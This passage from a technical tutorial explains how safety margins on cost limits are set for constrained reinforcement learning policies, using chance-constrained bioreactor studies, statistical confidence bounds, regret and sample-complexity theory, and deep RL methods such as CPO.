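4. Simulate each new policy, count the share of runs that succeed, and calculate a lower confidence bound on the true probability of success.
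5. Use these results to choose the next factors, train and simulate again, and stop when the bound is close to 1 − α.

The difference between the quantile and the average in step 2 measures how far an unlucky run strays from a typical one. If 95% of runs have g below 3 and the average is 0, lowering g by 3 in every run would keep 95% of them within the limit. Retraining doesn't lower g by the same amount in every run, so the factors in step 3 correct the result.

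Step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of minimising a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the factors tried so far and the squared gap between each bound and the target. It then tries the factors for which the model's prediction minus three standard deviations is lowest, which favours factors with a low predicted gap or an uncertain prediction. Petsagkourakis and colleagues started with five sets of factors and needed at most 13 further iterations.

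Suppose the robot's operator reviews the average cost of each month's 100 trips and wants it to stay within 25 in at least 95% of months. The first policy meets this limit in about half of months. The 95% quantile of its monthly averages is about 3.2 above their mean, so the initial back-off is 3.2. A policy trained to the tightened limit of 21.8 keeps the average within 25 in about 96% of months, slightly above the target, because the robot takes fewer fast trips and its monthly averages vary less. Multiplying the back-off by about 0.94, which gives the margin of 3 from the earlier example, would be enough if the designer knew the success probability exactly.

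### The Clopper-Pearson bound

A designer who simulates 1,000 months knows only how many of them succeeded. The Clopper-Pearson bound turns this count into a statement about the true probability. If k of n independent runs succeed, the lower bound at confidence 1 − ε is the probability p for which

Pr(k or more successes in n runs) = ε.

If the true probability were lower than p, a result at least this good would have a probability of less than ε. The bound is also the ε quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which most statistics packages can calculate. (The formula printed in the paper has ε where it needs 1 − ε, so it would usually give a number above the observed share.) If every run succeeds, the bound is ε raised to the power 1/n, which is 99.5% for 1,000 runs and 99% confidence.

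The table shows what it takes to establish a success probability with 99% confidence.

| Required success probability | Fewest runs, if none fails | Failures allowed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 34 |
| 99% | 459 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 | more runs needed |

With 1,000 simulated months, the robot therefore has to succeed in about 96.6% of them, and its margin rises from 3.0 to about 3.3. The extra 0.3 accounts for the limited number of simulations, and would almost disappear with 100,000 simulated months. Running more simulations is thus an easy way to recover reward, as long as the simulator is accurate.

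The search minimises the squared gap between the bound and the target, so it penalises a bound below the target as much as one equally far above it. Petsagkourakis and colleagues stopped when the squared gap fell below 0.0001, which a bound of 98.1% would satisfy when the target is 99%. Their theorem requires a bound at or above the target, so a designer should accept a policy only if its bound meets that requirement.

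The bound also covers only one policy, but the search may try 18. Each policy has a small chance of passing by luck, as in the earlier example of ten candidate policies. A simple fix is to set the maximum number of trials in advance, divide ε by that number, and simulate each new policy on fresh random numbers. For 18 trials, a target of 99% and 1,000 runs, this reduces the number of failures allowed from two to one.

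### Two bioreactor studies

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated reactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural colourant. The policy sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow for each of 12 intervals, and its reward depends mainly on the final product concentration. Nitrate must stay at or below 800 mg per litre, and the product must not exceed 1.1% of the biomass. A run succeeds only if it stays within both limits throughout.

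In the first study, the designer knows the reactor's equations but not the exact values of three parameters, so the simulator draws new values for each run, with a standard deviation of 10%. The starting concentrations also vary. In the second study, the designer has no equations and instead models the reactor's behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The training data are eight batches with varied control settings, each 12 intervals long, which gives only 96 transitions.

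| Study | Target | Successful runs without back-offs | Successful runs with back-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% |
| Model learned from eight batches | 95% | 24% | 97% |

Each result is a share of 1,000 simulated runs. The back-offs also reduced the amount of product, and a later section compares this loss with the gain in safety. The 97% result is about where the search should end, since the bound reaches 95% only when at least 96.6% of the runs succeed.

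Without back-offs, the policies broke a limit in a large share of runs, though by amounts so small that they are visible only in an enlarged inset of the plots. In the second study, the average run stayed just within the limits, so most runs broke one at some step.

The second study's results seem to come from runs of the learned model. If so, the 97% is the policy's success rate in a model built from eight batches, and its success rate in the reactor could be quite different. Checking that rate with 1,000 batches in a single reactor would take 27 years, because each batch takes ten days.

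The training method also affects the back-offs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a fixed multiple of any excess over the tightened limits. Petsagkourakis and colleagues call their choice of multiple arbitrary and say the guarantee doesn't depend on it. They are right, because the simulations test the finished policy however it was trained. But a weak penalty lets the policy exceed even the tightened limits, so larger back-offs are needed. A tuned back-off is therefore specific to its training set-up, and a designer who changes the penalty should tune it again.

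The search also doesn't account for reward. With two constraints there are two factors, and many combinations of them can bring the bound to 99%. Some combinations lose more reward than others because they tighten the limit that matters more for production. The algorithm stops at the first combination that meets the target, so a designer with several constraints should compare a few that meet it.

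### A Q-learning version that tightens the limits at decision time

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, apply back-offs to Q-learning. One neural network predicts how much reward each action will lead to. For each constraint, another network predicts the largest value that g will reach between now and the end of the run. At every step, the controller searches for the action with the most predicted reward among those for which

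predicted worst g + back-off ≤ 0.

Pan and colleagues use the second kind of network to avoid situations where a car respects every limit until it is too close to a wall to brake. A controller that looks only at the next step would need a large back-off to leave room for braking, but one that predicts the worst violation still to come can use a smaller back-off that covers only prediction errors and the randomness of the process.

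The back-offs are negative at the start of training, which loosens the limits. For example, the nitrate limit of 800 begins at 1,300 and tightens towards its real value during training. After training, the algorithm simulates the controller and adjusts the back-offs until the observed success rate meets the target. It uses Broyden's method, which estimates from earlier trials how the result responds to each back-off. With a single back-off, this amounts to drawing a straight line through two results, as in the robot example at the start of this section.

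The back-offs are applied when the controller chooses an action, so changing them doesn't in principle require training new networks, which is a big practical advantage. But the networks learned to predict outcomes under the behaviour seen in training, and a controller with larger back-offs behaves differently. The networks' predictions may therefore become less reliable the further the back-offs move.

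The method sets a separate target for each constraint and uses the same back-off at every time step. In the phycocyanin reactor, the target was a violation probability of 1% for each of the two limits, and the share of runs that broke either limit fell from 82% to 1%. In a second test, on a simulated reactor with limits on temperature and volume, the target was 10% and the share fell from 44% to 9%.

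These shares come from 400 runs. Pan and colleagues matched the observed share to the target without a confidence bound, though they mention that one could be used. Four failures in 400 runs show, at 99% confidence, only that the violation probability is below about 2.9%. Also, if two limits each have a target of 1%, up to 2% of runs can break at least one of them.

They compared their controller with a standard predictive controller, which violated limits in 53% and 66% of runs in the two tests. The predictive controller planned with a single set of parameter values and no back-offs, so the comparison shows the harm of ignoring uncertainty. It is little evidence about whether reinforcement learning is better than predictive control with a margin. Their controller chose its actions faster, in 0.03 seconds instead of 0.4.

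### Splitting a joint requirement into single ones

It is hard to derive a formula for each back-off from a requirement that all limits hold together. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) splits this requirement into one for each constraint using Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one event is no larger than the sum of the events' separate probabilities. If the process may fail in 0.1% of runs and has three constraints, each constraint can be allowed a third of that, about 0.033%. This works even if the violations are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they tend to happen together, because it counts the same bad runs more than once.

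Cantelli's inequality then gives the back-off for each constraint, using a standard deviation that a Gaussian process estimates at each step. This calculation replaces the simulations that set the initial back-offs in the earlier algorithm. With an allowance of 0.033%, however, the inequality gives a back-off of about 55 standard deviations, whereas 3.4 would be enough for a normal distribution. Each constraint therefore gets a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks its back-offs, and Bayesian optimisation tunes the factors as before. After such a large correction, the probabilities in the formula mean little, so the simulations have to establish whether the policy is safe.

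The formula also doesn't split the allowance across time steps, so each step gets the full 0.033% even though a run has six chances to break each limit. Dividing by six as well would make the initial back-offs even larger. The final simulations account for this because they count whole runs rather than single steps.

Mowbray and colleagues include reward in the search. They multiply the policy's average reward, less a small deduction for variability, by exp(−U), where U is the squared gap between the lower bound and the target. This discourages wasteful combinations but gives safety little weight. For a target of 99.9%, a policy with a bound of 90% would lose only about 1% of its score, so a 2% gain in reward could outweigh the shortfall. Their final policy broke no limits, but a designer who copies this objective should reject policies with bounds below the target.

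Their main contribution is a way to handle errors in the model. They point out that earlier back-off methods ignore the difference between the simulator and the real process, and that an optimiser will exploit the model's mathematical quirks. Their reward therefore includes a penalty that grows with the Gaussian process's uncertainty, which keeps the policy in conditions that the data cover.

They tested this on a simulated process in which microalgae produce lutein over six one-day intervals. They trained the Gaussian process on 32 batches, then ran the finished policy on the original equations, which stood in for the real plant. All 500 runs stayed within all three limits, both in the learned model and on the original equations, and the average reward was almost the same (15.29 and 15.23).

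This is better evidence than a test in the model used for training, but the "real" process is still a simulation. Its parameters vary by 5%, which the paper calls a common lower bound for such processes. With 99% confidence, 500 runs without a failure show only that the success probability is at least 99.1%. Showing that it meets the 99.9% target at the same confidence would take 4,603 runs without a failure.

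### Later work

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe these three methods and no later one that tunes back-offs for a reinforcement learning policy. Two of the survey's authors helped develop the three methods and would probably know of a direct successor. For limits known in advance, the survey also describes a method by Burtea and Tsay that solves a constrained optimisation problem over the learned reward predictions at every step.

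Research on predictive control has made more progress on testing several back-offs. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) tested neural networks that imitate a predictive controller for a kite, which pulls on a tether and has to stay above a minimum height. It compared back-offs of 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres on the same 1,388 simulated runs. A controller passed if at most three runs broke the height limit, which established with 99.9999% confidence that the violation probability was at most 2%. The 2-metre back-off failed because its fourth-worst run was 0.27 metres below the minimum height. Both 4 and 6 metres passed, and the designers preferred 4 because it gave more thrust.

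Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, extend this test to several performance measures at once, such as the size of the violations and the time needed for calculation. If a designer compares M controllers on K measures, a sufficient number of runs is

N ≥ (1/ε) × (r − 1 + L + √(2(r − 1)L)), with L = ln(MK/δ).

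Here ε is the largest acceptable probability of a result worse than the r-th worst in the test, and 1 − δ is the confidence. For the kite, M = 4, K = 1, r = 4, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.000001, which gives 1,388 runs. Because M appears inside a logarithm, testing 54 controllers instead of four would raise the number of runs only to about 1,560. Gracia and colleagues tested 54 settings on 1,156 runs.

The designer has to fix the list of controllers before the test runs start. Bayesian optimisation chooses each new policy after seeing earlier results, so it can't use this formula on one shared set of runs. A designer with enough compute could instead train policies at ten or twenty margins, then test them all together. This is less efficient than the search, but the training can run in parallel, and the results show how reward and safety change across the range of margins.

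Some recent methods use data from operation to improve the model. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) updates a Gaussian process after every batch. Requiring the limits to hold with 95% probability reduced violations by a factor of ten to a hundred. The controller made much less product at first, but its output rose steadily with each batch, presumably because the model became more certain and the controller could work closer to the limits. The first batch had no violations in 20 simulations, but at 95% confidence this shows only that the probability of success is at least 86%.

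*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) handles a chance constraint without back-offs. It adds information to the state and uses a Lagrange multiplier to turn the constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The two problems are equivalent in theory, but the learning scheme is approximate, and the paper leaves bounding its error to future work. Without that bound, a designer would still need simulations to check the policy, and perhaps a margin to correct it.

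### When the simulator is wrong

The lower bound covers only the chance that the simulated runs were unrepresentative of the simulator. Suppose the fast route also costs 40 in the robot's simulator but 50 in reality. In simulation, the monthly requirement allows 50 fast trips in 100, and the search ends with a policy that takes the fast route on about 41.5% of trips. At least 95% of simulated months stay within the limit. At the real cost, only 37 fast trips fit within the budget, and the policy stays within the limit in about 21% of months.

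A designer who doesn't know a parameter can have the simulator draw it at random for each run, as in the first bioreactor study. A 95% success rate could then mean that every plant fails in 5% of its runs, or that 95% of possible plants never fail and the rest always do. A real plant has one set of parameters, so in the second case an unlucky plant would fail in every run. Where this matters, the designer should group the simulated runs by parameter value and look at the worst group.

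Starting conditions can cause the same problem. Mowbray and colleagues warn that their policy will probably perform worse if a batch starts from a state outside the range used in training.

### Retraining and infeasible back-offs

The methods of Petsagkourakis and colleagues and of Mowbray and colleagues train a new policy for every back-off they try. The first algorithm saves much of the work by starting each training run from the previous policy. In their studies, one run could still use up to 200 rounds of 1,000 simulated batches. This is practical for a reactor with three state variables, but if a policy takes a week to train, 18 trials in sequence would take more than four months. For such a policy, it makes sense to tune a single margin with the straight-line method and accept a slightly larger margin than necessary.

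The certificate belongs to a particular trained policy, so the designer has to simulate again after every retraining, even if the margin hasn't changed.

A large back-off can leave no feasible policy. The robot can't average less than 10 per trip, so no policy can meet a margin above 15. Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn about this problem, which is easy to miss in their method because training with a fixed penalty always returns a policy, even when the tightened limits can't be met. The designer should check in simulation that the policy respects the tightened limits on average. If it doesn't, and a larger back-off no longer raises the success rate, the remaining options are better control of the process, a more accurate model or a looser requirement.

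## Set the margin from statistical confidence while learning

Where no simulator is accurate enough, the agent has to learn the cost from its own data. The designer can use the same data to calculate a confidence bound on the estimate and set the margin from it. The designer can add a confidence width to every cost estimate before optimising, or leave the estimates alone and tighten the limit. Researchers call both methods pessimism about cost. Both are meant to ensure that, with high probability, every policy that passes the check has a true cost within the budget. The proofs mostly cover tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions, so the agent can keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

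### Add a width to each estimate

Suppose the cost of a fast trip varies with the traffic, anywhere from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, while the slow route always costs 10. The operator has to estimate the fast route's average from n trips. By Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity, there is at least a 95% probability that the true average is no higher than the sample average plus

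100 × √(ln 20 / 2n).

The robot then plans as if the fast route cost this much. If the sample average happens to be exactly 50, the results are:

| Fast trips observed | Width added to the cost | Share of fast trips | True average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.7 | 19% | 17.6 | 6.76 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 29% | 21.5 | 7.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 34% | 23.7 | 7.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 36% | 24.6 | 7.46 |

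With unlimited data, the robot would reach the best feasible reward, 7.5. If the sample average after 100 trips had been 40 through bad luck, the padded cost would be 52.2 and the robot would still stay within its limit.

An agent with many states needs confidence widths that hold for all of them at once. With 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and 80,000 episodes, there are 40 million combinations to cover, but splitting the 5% failure probability among them makes each width only 2.6 times larger. Like Lam's margin, the widths then hold for whichever policy the optimiser picks, and they are larger for policies that rely on rarely tried actions.

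The drawback is that the confidence widths add up over an episode, as any per-step error bound does, even though independent errors would partly cancel.

Padding the costs isn't enough if the agent also has to learn where its actions lead. Suppose an action has led into a hazard on 10% of 100 attempts, and being in the hazard costs 40. The true probability could plausibly be 16%, which would add 2.4 to the expected cost even if the 40 is exact. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a cost estimate with three parts:

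padded cost = average observed cost + width for the cost + width for the transitions.

With high probability, a policy's true total cost is provably at most its padded total, calculated under any transition model consistent with the data. Keeping the padded total within the budget therefore keeps the true total within it.

The transition width determines how much reward the agent gives up. An earlier algorithm, DOPE, multiplied every error in a transition probability by a factor proportional to H, the number of steps in an episode, because the maximum remaining cost is proportional to H. Yu and colleagues bound the variance of the remaining cost over a whole episode, which replaces 2H with 8√H in the leading term. That is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps, and their formula also has terms that DOPE's lacks.

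### Allowing a small violation or none

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) shows how much extra data a strict guarantee requires in discounted problems, given a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The policy must collect at least b of a second reward, so tightening the constraint raises b, whereas tightening a cost budget lowers d. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so neither discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

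Vaswani and colleagues draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimate the transition probabilities from them, and plan in the estimated model with an adjusted floor. They consider two goals. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to fall short of both the best reward and the floor by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same shortfall in reward but requires the policy to meet the floor.

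For the relaxed goal, the algorithm lowers the floor by 3ε/8. This ensures that the true best policy still passes in the estimated model, where an unlucky sample could otherwise make it look infeasible. A designer who reuses an algorithm with this kind of guarantee should therefore check whether it raises or lowers the floor, because lowering it may use up some of the margin.

For the strict goal they raise the floor by a margin

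Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ / 20,

where ζ is the Slater constant, the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the floor. (The theorem has 20 as the divisor and the proof has 40, but either value leaves the reward loss below ε.) For the delivery robot, the Slater constant is the limit minus the cost of always going slowly, 25 − 10 = 15. The argument has three parts:

1. The returned policy meets the true floor. In the estimated model it collects at least b + Δ, less a small optimisation error. If the estimated total for this policy is wrong by no more than Δ minus that optimisation error, the true total is at least b.
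2. The margin loses a limited amount of reward. The truly best policy may fail the raised floor in the estimated model, but it passes a floor of b − Δ if its estimate is wrong by at most Δ. Raising the floor from b − Δ to b + Δ lowers the best estimated reward by at most 2Δλ*, where the Lagrange multiplier λ* acts as the price of the margin.
3. The multiplier has an upper bound. After the tightening and the estimation errors, the safest policy still has at least ζ/2 to spare. Since the best reward must be at least the safest policy's reward plus λ* times what it has to spare, and no total reward exceeds roughly 1/(1 − γ), λ* is at most about 2 / (ζ(1 − γ)).

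The margin therefore reduces the return by at most about 4Δ / (ζ(1 − γ)), which is ε/5 with a divisor of 20 and ε/10 with 40. The rest of ε covers errors in the estimated rewards and the optimisation.

The number of samples follows from the margin. Allowing violations of up to ε takes a number of samples proportional to

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

for S states and A actions, which matches the known requirement for problems without any constraint. A strict guarantee requires cost estimates accurate to about ε(1 − γ)ζ instead of ε. Putting this smaller error into the same expression gives

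SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

The ratio between the two is 1 / ((1 − γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the strict guarantee needs about 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows the ratio for other Slater constants, and the margin when ε is 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

| Slater constant ζ | Margin (divisor 20) | Samples compared with the relaxed goal |
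|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0.005 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 10,000 times |

A tight problem thus gets a smaller margin because it has less room for one, so the data have to be more accurate. Suppose the robot has a direct route that earns 10 and costs exactly 25, and that its slow route earns 6 as before. If the slow route costs 10, a margin of 1.5 moves a tenth of the trips to it and loses 0.4 of reward. If the slow route costs 24.9, a margin of only 0.01 loses just as much. The operator would then have to know the costs 150 times more accurately, which takes 22,500 times as many trips.

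No algorithm can avoid this sample requirement in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of problems that differ only in one transition probability, which determines whether a rewarding action fits within the budget. Any algorithm that reliably meets the strict goal has to tell these problems apart, and the number of samples this takes matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The result concerns the hardest problems of a given size, so a particular problem may need far fewer samples.

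Their formula also requires the Slater constant, which a designer rarely knows in advance. They show how to estimate it to within a factor of two without raising the order of the total number of samples required.

### Why the safest policy needs room to spare

If the safest policy only just meets the limit, the Slater constant is zero and any margin leaves no feasible policy. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) study learning from a fixed dataset, with constraints that are again floors. They prove that for any algorithm and any number of samples N, there is a problem with no Slater point (a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack) in which the expected violation is at least of order 1/√N.

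For example, suppose the robot has only two routes, one with an average cost exactly at the limit of 25 and one with a slightly higher average, and both costs vary from trip to trip. If the difference is small compared with the noise in N observations, the robot will often choose the wrong route, and it has no lower-cost route to fall back on. Quadrupling N halves the difference it can miss but never reduces it to zero. Small violations may be acceptable here, but a designer who needs none has to loosen the limit or give the robot a safer option.

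Chen and colleagues assume that a Slater point exists, meaning a policy that satisfies the constraint with known slack φ/(1 − γ). They then get zero violation with high probability by using a margin of 5φε, which is exactly half the slack at their largest allowed ε. Vaswani and colleagues also keep the margin below half the Slater constant. With a larger margin, the third part of their argument gives a worse bound on the multiplier, so the margin may sacrifice a lot of reward. For the robot, half the slack is 7.5.

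A margin cannot make up for data that are missing altogether. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only policies that take each action, in each state, at most ψ times as often as the dataset does. In the earlier example, 5% of the logged trips were fast and the best policy takes the fast route on 37.5% of trips, so ψ must be at least 7.5. If the designer sets ψ too low, the guarantee weakens for the constraints as well as the reward. For this case, Chen and colleagues add a procedure that repeatedly doubles ψ, checks each policy's safety, and stops when the reward no longer improves noticeably.

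An agent that learns by acting in the real environment starts with no data, so every confidence width is at its largest and the agent can't show that any policy is safe. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and that it knows this cost. For the robot, this policy could be to always go slowly. Yu and colleagues consider the assumption necessary because a new agent has no information about its environment. Earlier algorithms with both zero violation and a bound on lost reward also rely on it.

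The baseline's slack affects how much reward the agent loses while it learns. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best feasible policy, added up over all episodes. With K episodes, the bound of Yu and colleagues is of order

H^2.5 × S√(AK) / (budget − baseline cost).

Raising the baseline's cost from 10 to 20 cuts the robot's slack from 15 to 5, which triples the bound. This is a reason to look for a very safe starting policy, even if it earns little reward.

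### Margins that shrink as data arrive

A margin that suits the first week of learning is larger than necessary after a year. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm that reduces the margin after every episode. The paper uses strong violation, which is the sum of only the positive violations. If the budget is 25 and the robot's policy averages 20 in one episode and 30 in the next, the ordinary sum of violations is 0, but the strong violation is 5.

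FlexDOME extends the Lagrangian method, again with a floor as the constraint. The plain method tends to swing above and below the limit, so FlexDOME adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large multipliers. The weight τₜ on these terms is t^(−1/6) in episode t, and the margin mₜ shrinks at the same rate apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, a margin of 6 would fall to 3 after 64 episodes, 1.5 after 4,096 and 0.75 after 262,144.

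For each episode after a warm-up period, Zuo and colleagues prove two bounds:

reward shortfall ≤ Eₜ + H ln(A) τₜ + (H/Ξ) mₜ

violation ≤ Eₜ + (4H/Ξ) τₜ − mₜ, or zero if this is negative.

Here Ξ is the slack of some strictly feasible policy, and Eₜ depends on how far the current policy and multiplier are from their targets. The second bound subtracts the margin, which directly offsets the errors. The first bound adds it with a factor of H/Ξ, so the margin loses more reward when even the safest policy has little slack.

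The schedule has to keep the margin above the errors. The error from the starting policy shrinks like t^(−1/2) and the error from finite learning steps like t^(−1/3). The errors from estimating the environment and from the extra terms shrink most slowly, at about t^(−1/6). A margin that shrank faster than that would eventually fall below them, and the violations would add up without limit. A margin that shrinks at the same rate, with a large enough constant in front, eventually exceeds all four errors, and violations stop. The total strong violation over T episodes then stays constant up to logarithmic factors, while the total regret grows like T^(5/6).

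Several earlier methods have a regret of only √T, but their strong violation also grows like √T. By comparison, the FlexDOME schedule gives up reward for safety. Some older algorithms also use shrinking margins, but they compare the sum of the margins with the sum of the errors, which is enough only if staying under budget in one episode makes up for going over in another.

The constant total includes violations during the warm-up period, which lasts until the margin is at most half of Ξ. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every warm-up episode. Unlike the agent of Yu and colleagues, this one doesn't need a known safe policy, but it may behave unsafely at first. It does need the value of Ξ, which appears in the formula for the margin.

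Zuo and colleagues also prove that after enough episodes the current policy violates no constraints and is close to optimal. This is useful because a designer usually deploys the last policy, while many guarantees cover only an average over all policies. However, the proof assumes that the agent knows the environment, so it shows that the optimisation converges but leaves out the estimation error that makes a margin necessary during learning.

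### When the limit is also an estimate

Sometimes the designer doesn't know the limit itself. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads and the safe dose of a new drug. Their agent observes noisy samples of the threshold as it acts, and averages those from a recent window of episodes that grows over time. After N samples for a given state, action and step, the confidence width is the smaller of H and

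√(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ) / N),

where m is the number of constraints, T the number of episodes and δ the failure probability. With one constraint, δ = 0.1 and the problem size used above, the width is 4.5 after 100 samples, almost the entire possible range of 5. It falls to 0.45 after 10,000.

The constraint is a floor, so the pessimistic version adds this width to the estimated threshold; for a cost budget, the designer would subtract it. An operator who estimates the robot's limit at 25 ± 2 should plan for 23 and also add a margin to the cost estimates, because overestimating the limit and underestimating the cost lead to the same kind of violation.

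Zuo and He also consider an optimistic version, which subtracts the width from the floor to encourage exploration. They prove that regret and violation both grow at most like √T, where episodes above the floor can offset violations in others. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero over time, but this guarantee is much weaker than zero violation. The stated width covers only noise around a fixed average threshold, so if a regulator changed the limit halfway through, old samples would bias the estimate until they left the window.

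FlexDOME estimates an unknown threshold more simply, by averaging all past samples. The error in this average shrinks like t^(−1/2), much faster than the margin, so the margin can cover it. In a test with noisy thresholds, the agent performed almost as well as one that knew the true threshold.

### Why these formulas rarely work for neural networks

The constants in the margin formula are too large even for small tabular problems. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, where the constraint total can't exceed 5. Even with the largest possible slack of 2.5, their formula gives a margin of about 26,000 at the start and about 4,900 after all 80,000 episodes of the experiment. The warm-up period would last more than 10²⁷ episodes.

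They therefore multiplied the margin by 0.00001, which reduced it to between about 0.26 and 0.05. With this setting, FlexDOME was the only one of three algorithms to keep violations near zero when the thresholds were noisy, but it had slightly more regret than its closest competitor when the thresholds were fixed. The experiments support the idea of a shrinking margin, but the theorem doesn't cover the scaled-down margin. They chose the multiplier by trying several values and watching the violations, so in effect they tuned the margin by simulation.

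The other formulas have similar problems. The transition width of Yu and colleagues contains the term 10⁴H²S², multiplied by a squared logarithm and divided by the number of visits. On the same problem, an action would need about 40 billion visits in a given state and step before this term fell to 1, the maximum cost of a single step. For 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = ζ = 1, the final step in the proof of Vaswani and colleagues requires almost 80 trillion samples per state-action pair for a 90% guarantee. Applying their inequalities more carefully still gives over a trillion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and were not meant as practical recommendations. The theory does correctly describe how the requirement depends on the discount, the slack and the target error.

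Visit counts are little use in the large state spaces where neural networks are usually needed. A robot with ten sensors that each have ten possible readings has ten billion states, and it will visit few of them more than once. Almost every confidence width then stays at its maximum, and the agent can't leave its baseline policy. A network does generalise from one state to similar ones, but a bound that relied on this would have to account for how well the network generalises, which is rarely known.

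Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adjust the policy's parameters directly instead of using tables. They add a pessimistic term δ, smaller than the slack of the safest policy, to the constraint and prove that the average violation over training is zero once the training length T is large enough. If δ shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), or T^(−1/2) for some objectives, the average reward still approaches the optimum as fast as it does without the term.

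The proof assumes that the parameters can represent every possible policy, and that small changes in behaviour always correspond to small changes in the parameters. Ying and colleagues suggest that large networks can meet the first condition, but both conditions are hard to check for a particular network. The proof also omits sampling error, because they leave the method's sample complexity for future work. Their experiment uses a neural network with two layers of 64 units, but it tests the version without the pessimistic term.

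The final network can also exceed the budget when average violation is zero, because policies from earlier in training that stayed under budget can offset it. To achieve the average violation, the designer would have to save every policy and pick one at random for each episode. Vaswani and colleagues return such a mixture, which is manageable for tabular policies but awkward for thousands of networks.

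The slack, which is the gap between the cost limit and the safest policy's cost, is still easy to estimate. A designer can train a network to minimise cost alone, measure its cost on fresh episodes, add an allowance for sampling noise, and subtract the total from the limit. The true slack is very likely at least this large, and it may be larger if training missed a safer policy. If the estimate is 15, as it is for the robot, a margin of 3 leaves plenty of room. If it is 2, the same margin may leave no feasible policy, and the designer should reduce the estimation error or find a safer fallback before choosing a margin.

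## Lower the cost limit in deep reinforcement learning

The simplest way to add a safety margin for a neural network policy is to lower the cost limit in the training configuration, for example from 25 to 22. The margins from tabular theory are far too large for networks, so designers choose the lower limit by trial and error. A policy can exceed the intended limit because training underestimates its cost, or because the estimated cost itself ends up over the limit, which is called a tracking error. Suppose the limit is 25, the training log shows an estimated cost of 27, and fresh episodes average 30. The underestimate is then 3 and the tracking error is 2. A lower limit can offset both errors, but a better cost signal or a better multiplier update may remove one of them.

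### CPO's worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Before each update, CPO has episodes from the current policy π and must predict the cost of a new policy π′:

predicted C(π′) = C(π) + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ).

The cost advantage of an action is the extra expected cost of taking it once, compared with following the current policy. CPO predicts a new policy's cost by averaging this advantage over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there. It then searches for the most rewarding policy with a predicted cost of at most d. The search stays inside a trust region, which caps the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at a step size δ.

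The prediction is imperfect because the new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is limited:

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the allowed excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 14 units. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a discounted budget of about 2.5, so the allowed excess is more than five times the budget. If ε is 0.1, the allowed excess is 140, which is more than the discounted cost of 100 for an agent that is unsafe at every step.

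A margin of 14 would therefore leave no feasible policy. Smaller steps would shrink the bound, but only in proportion to the square root of δ. Bounding the excess at 0.25, a tenth of the budget, would require a δ of about 0.000003, some 3,000 times smaller than the usual value. Achiam and colleagues considered an update with a built-in margin that grows with the distance from the old policy. It would guarantee that every policy stays within the limit, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice. Their experiments used limits between 0.1 and 10 and γ = 0.995, which makes the bound four times larger.

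The bound also assumes that the algorithm knows the old policy's cost and advantages exactly. It accounts only for the change in visited states, so a biased cost critic would add further error.

### Lower limits under two update rules

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried to eliminate violations in Safety Gym. With a limit of 0.5, the average costs of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both fell to 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither algorithm reached zero, even after converging. He et al. then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet because costs are never negative. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but lost a lot of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

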